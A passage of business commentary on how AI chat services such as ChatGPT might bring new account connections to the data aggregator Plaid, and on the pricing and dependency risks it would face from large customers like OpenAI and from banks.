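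The AI companies could also bring Plaid people who have never used a budgeting app. Fifteen percent of US consumers, or tens of millions of adults, use ChatGPT for money questions, while Monarch has perhaps a million subscribers. If even a small share of those ChatGPT users link an account, Plaid could gain more connections than it would lose from apps that shrink or close.

Plaid risks becoming dependent on a few very large customers. A budgeting app with 50,000 users has little power to negotiate, while OpenAI could demand a much lower price or split its business among several aggregators, as Monarch does. Banks may also raise Plaid's costs, as JPMorgan tried to do in 2025. Plaid would then have less revenue from OpenAI and higher costs, and small budgeting apps could end up paying more for their data than OpenAI does.
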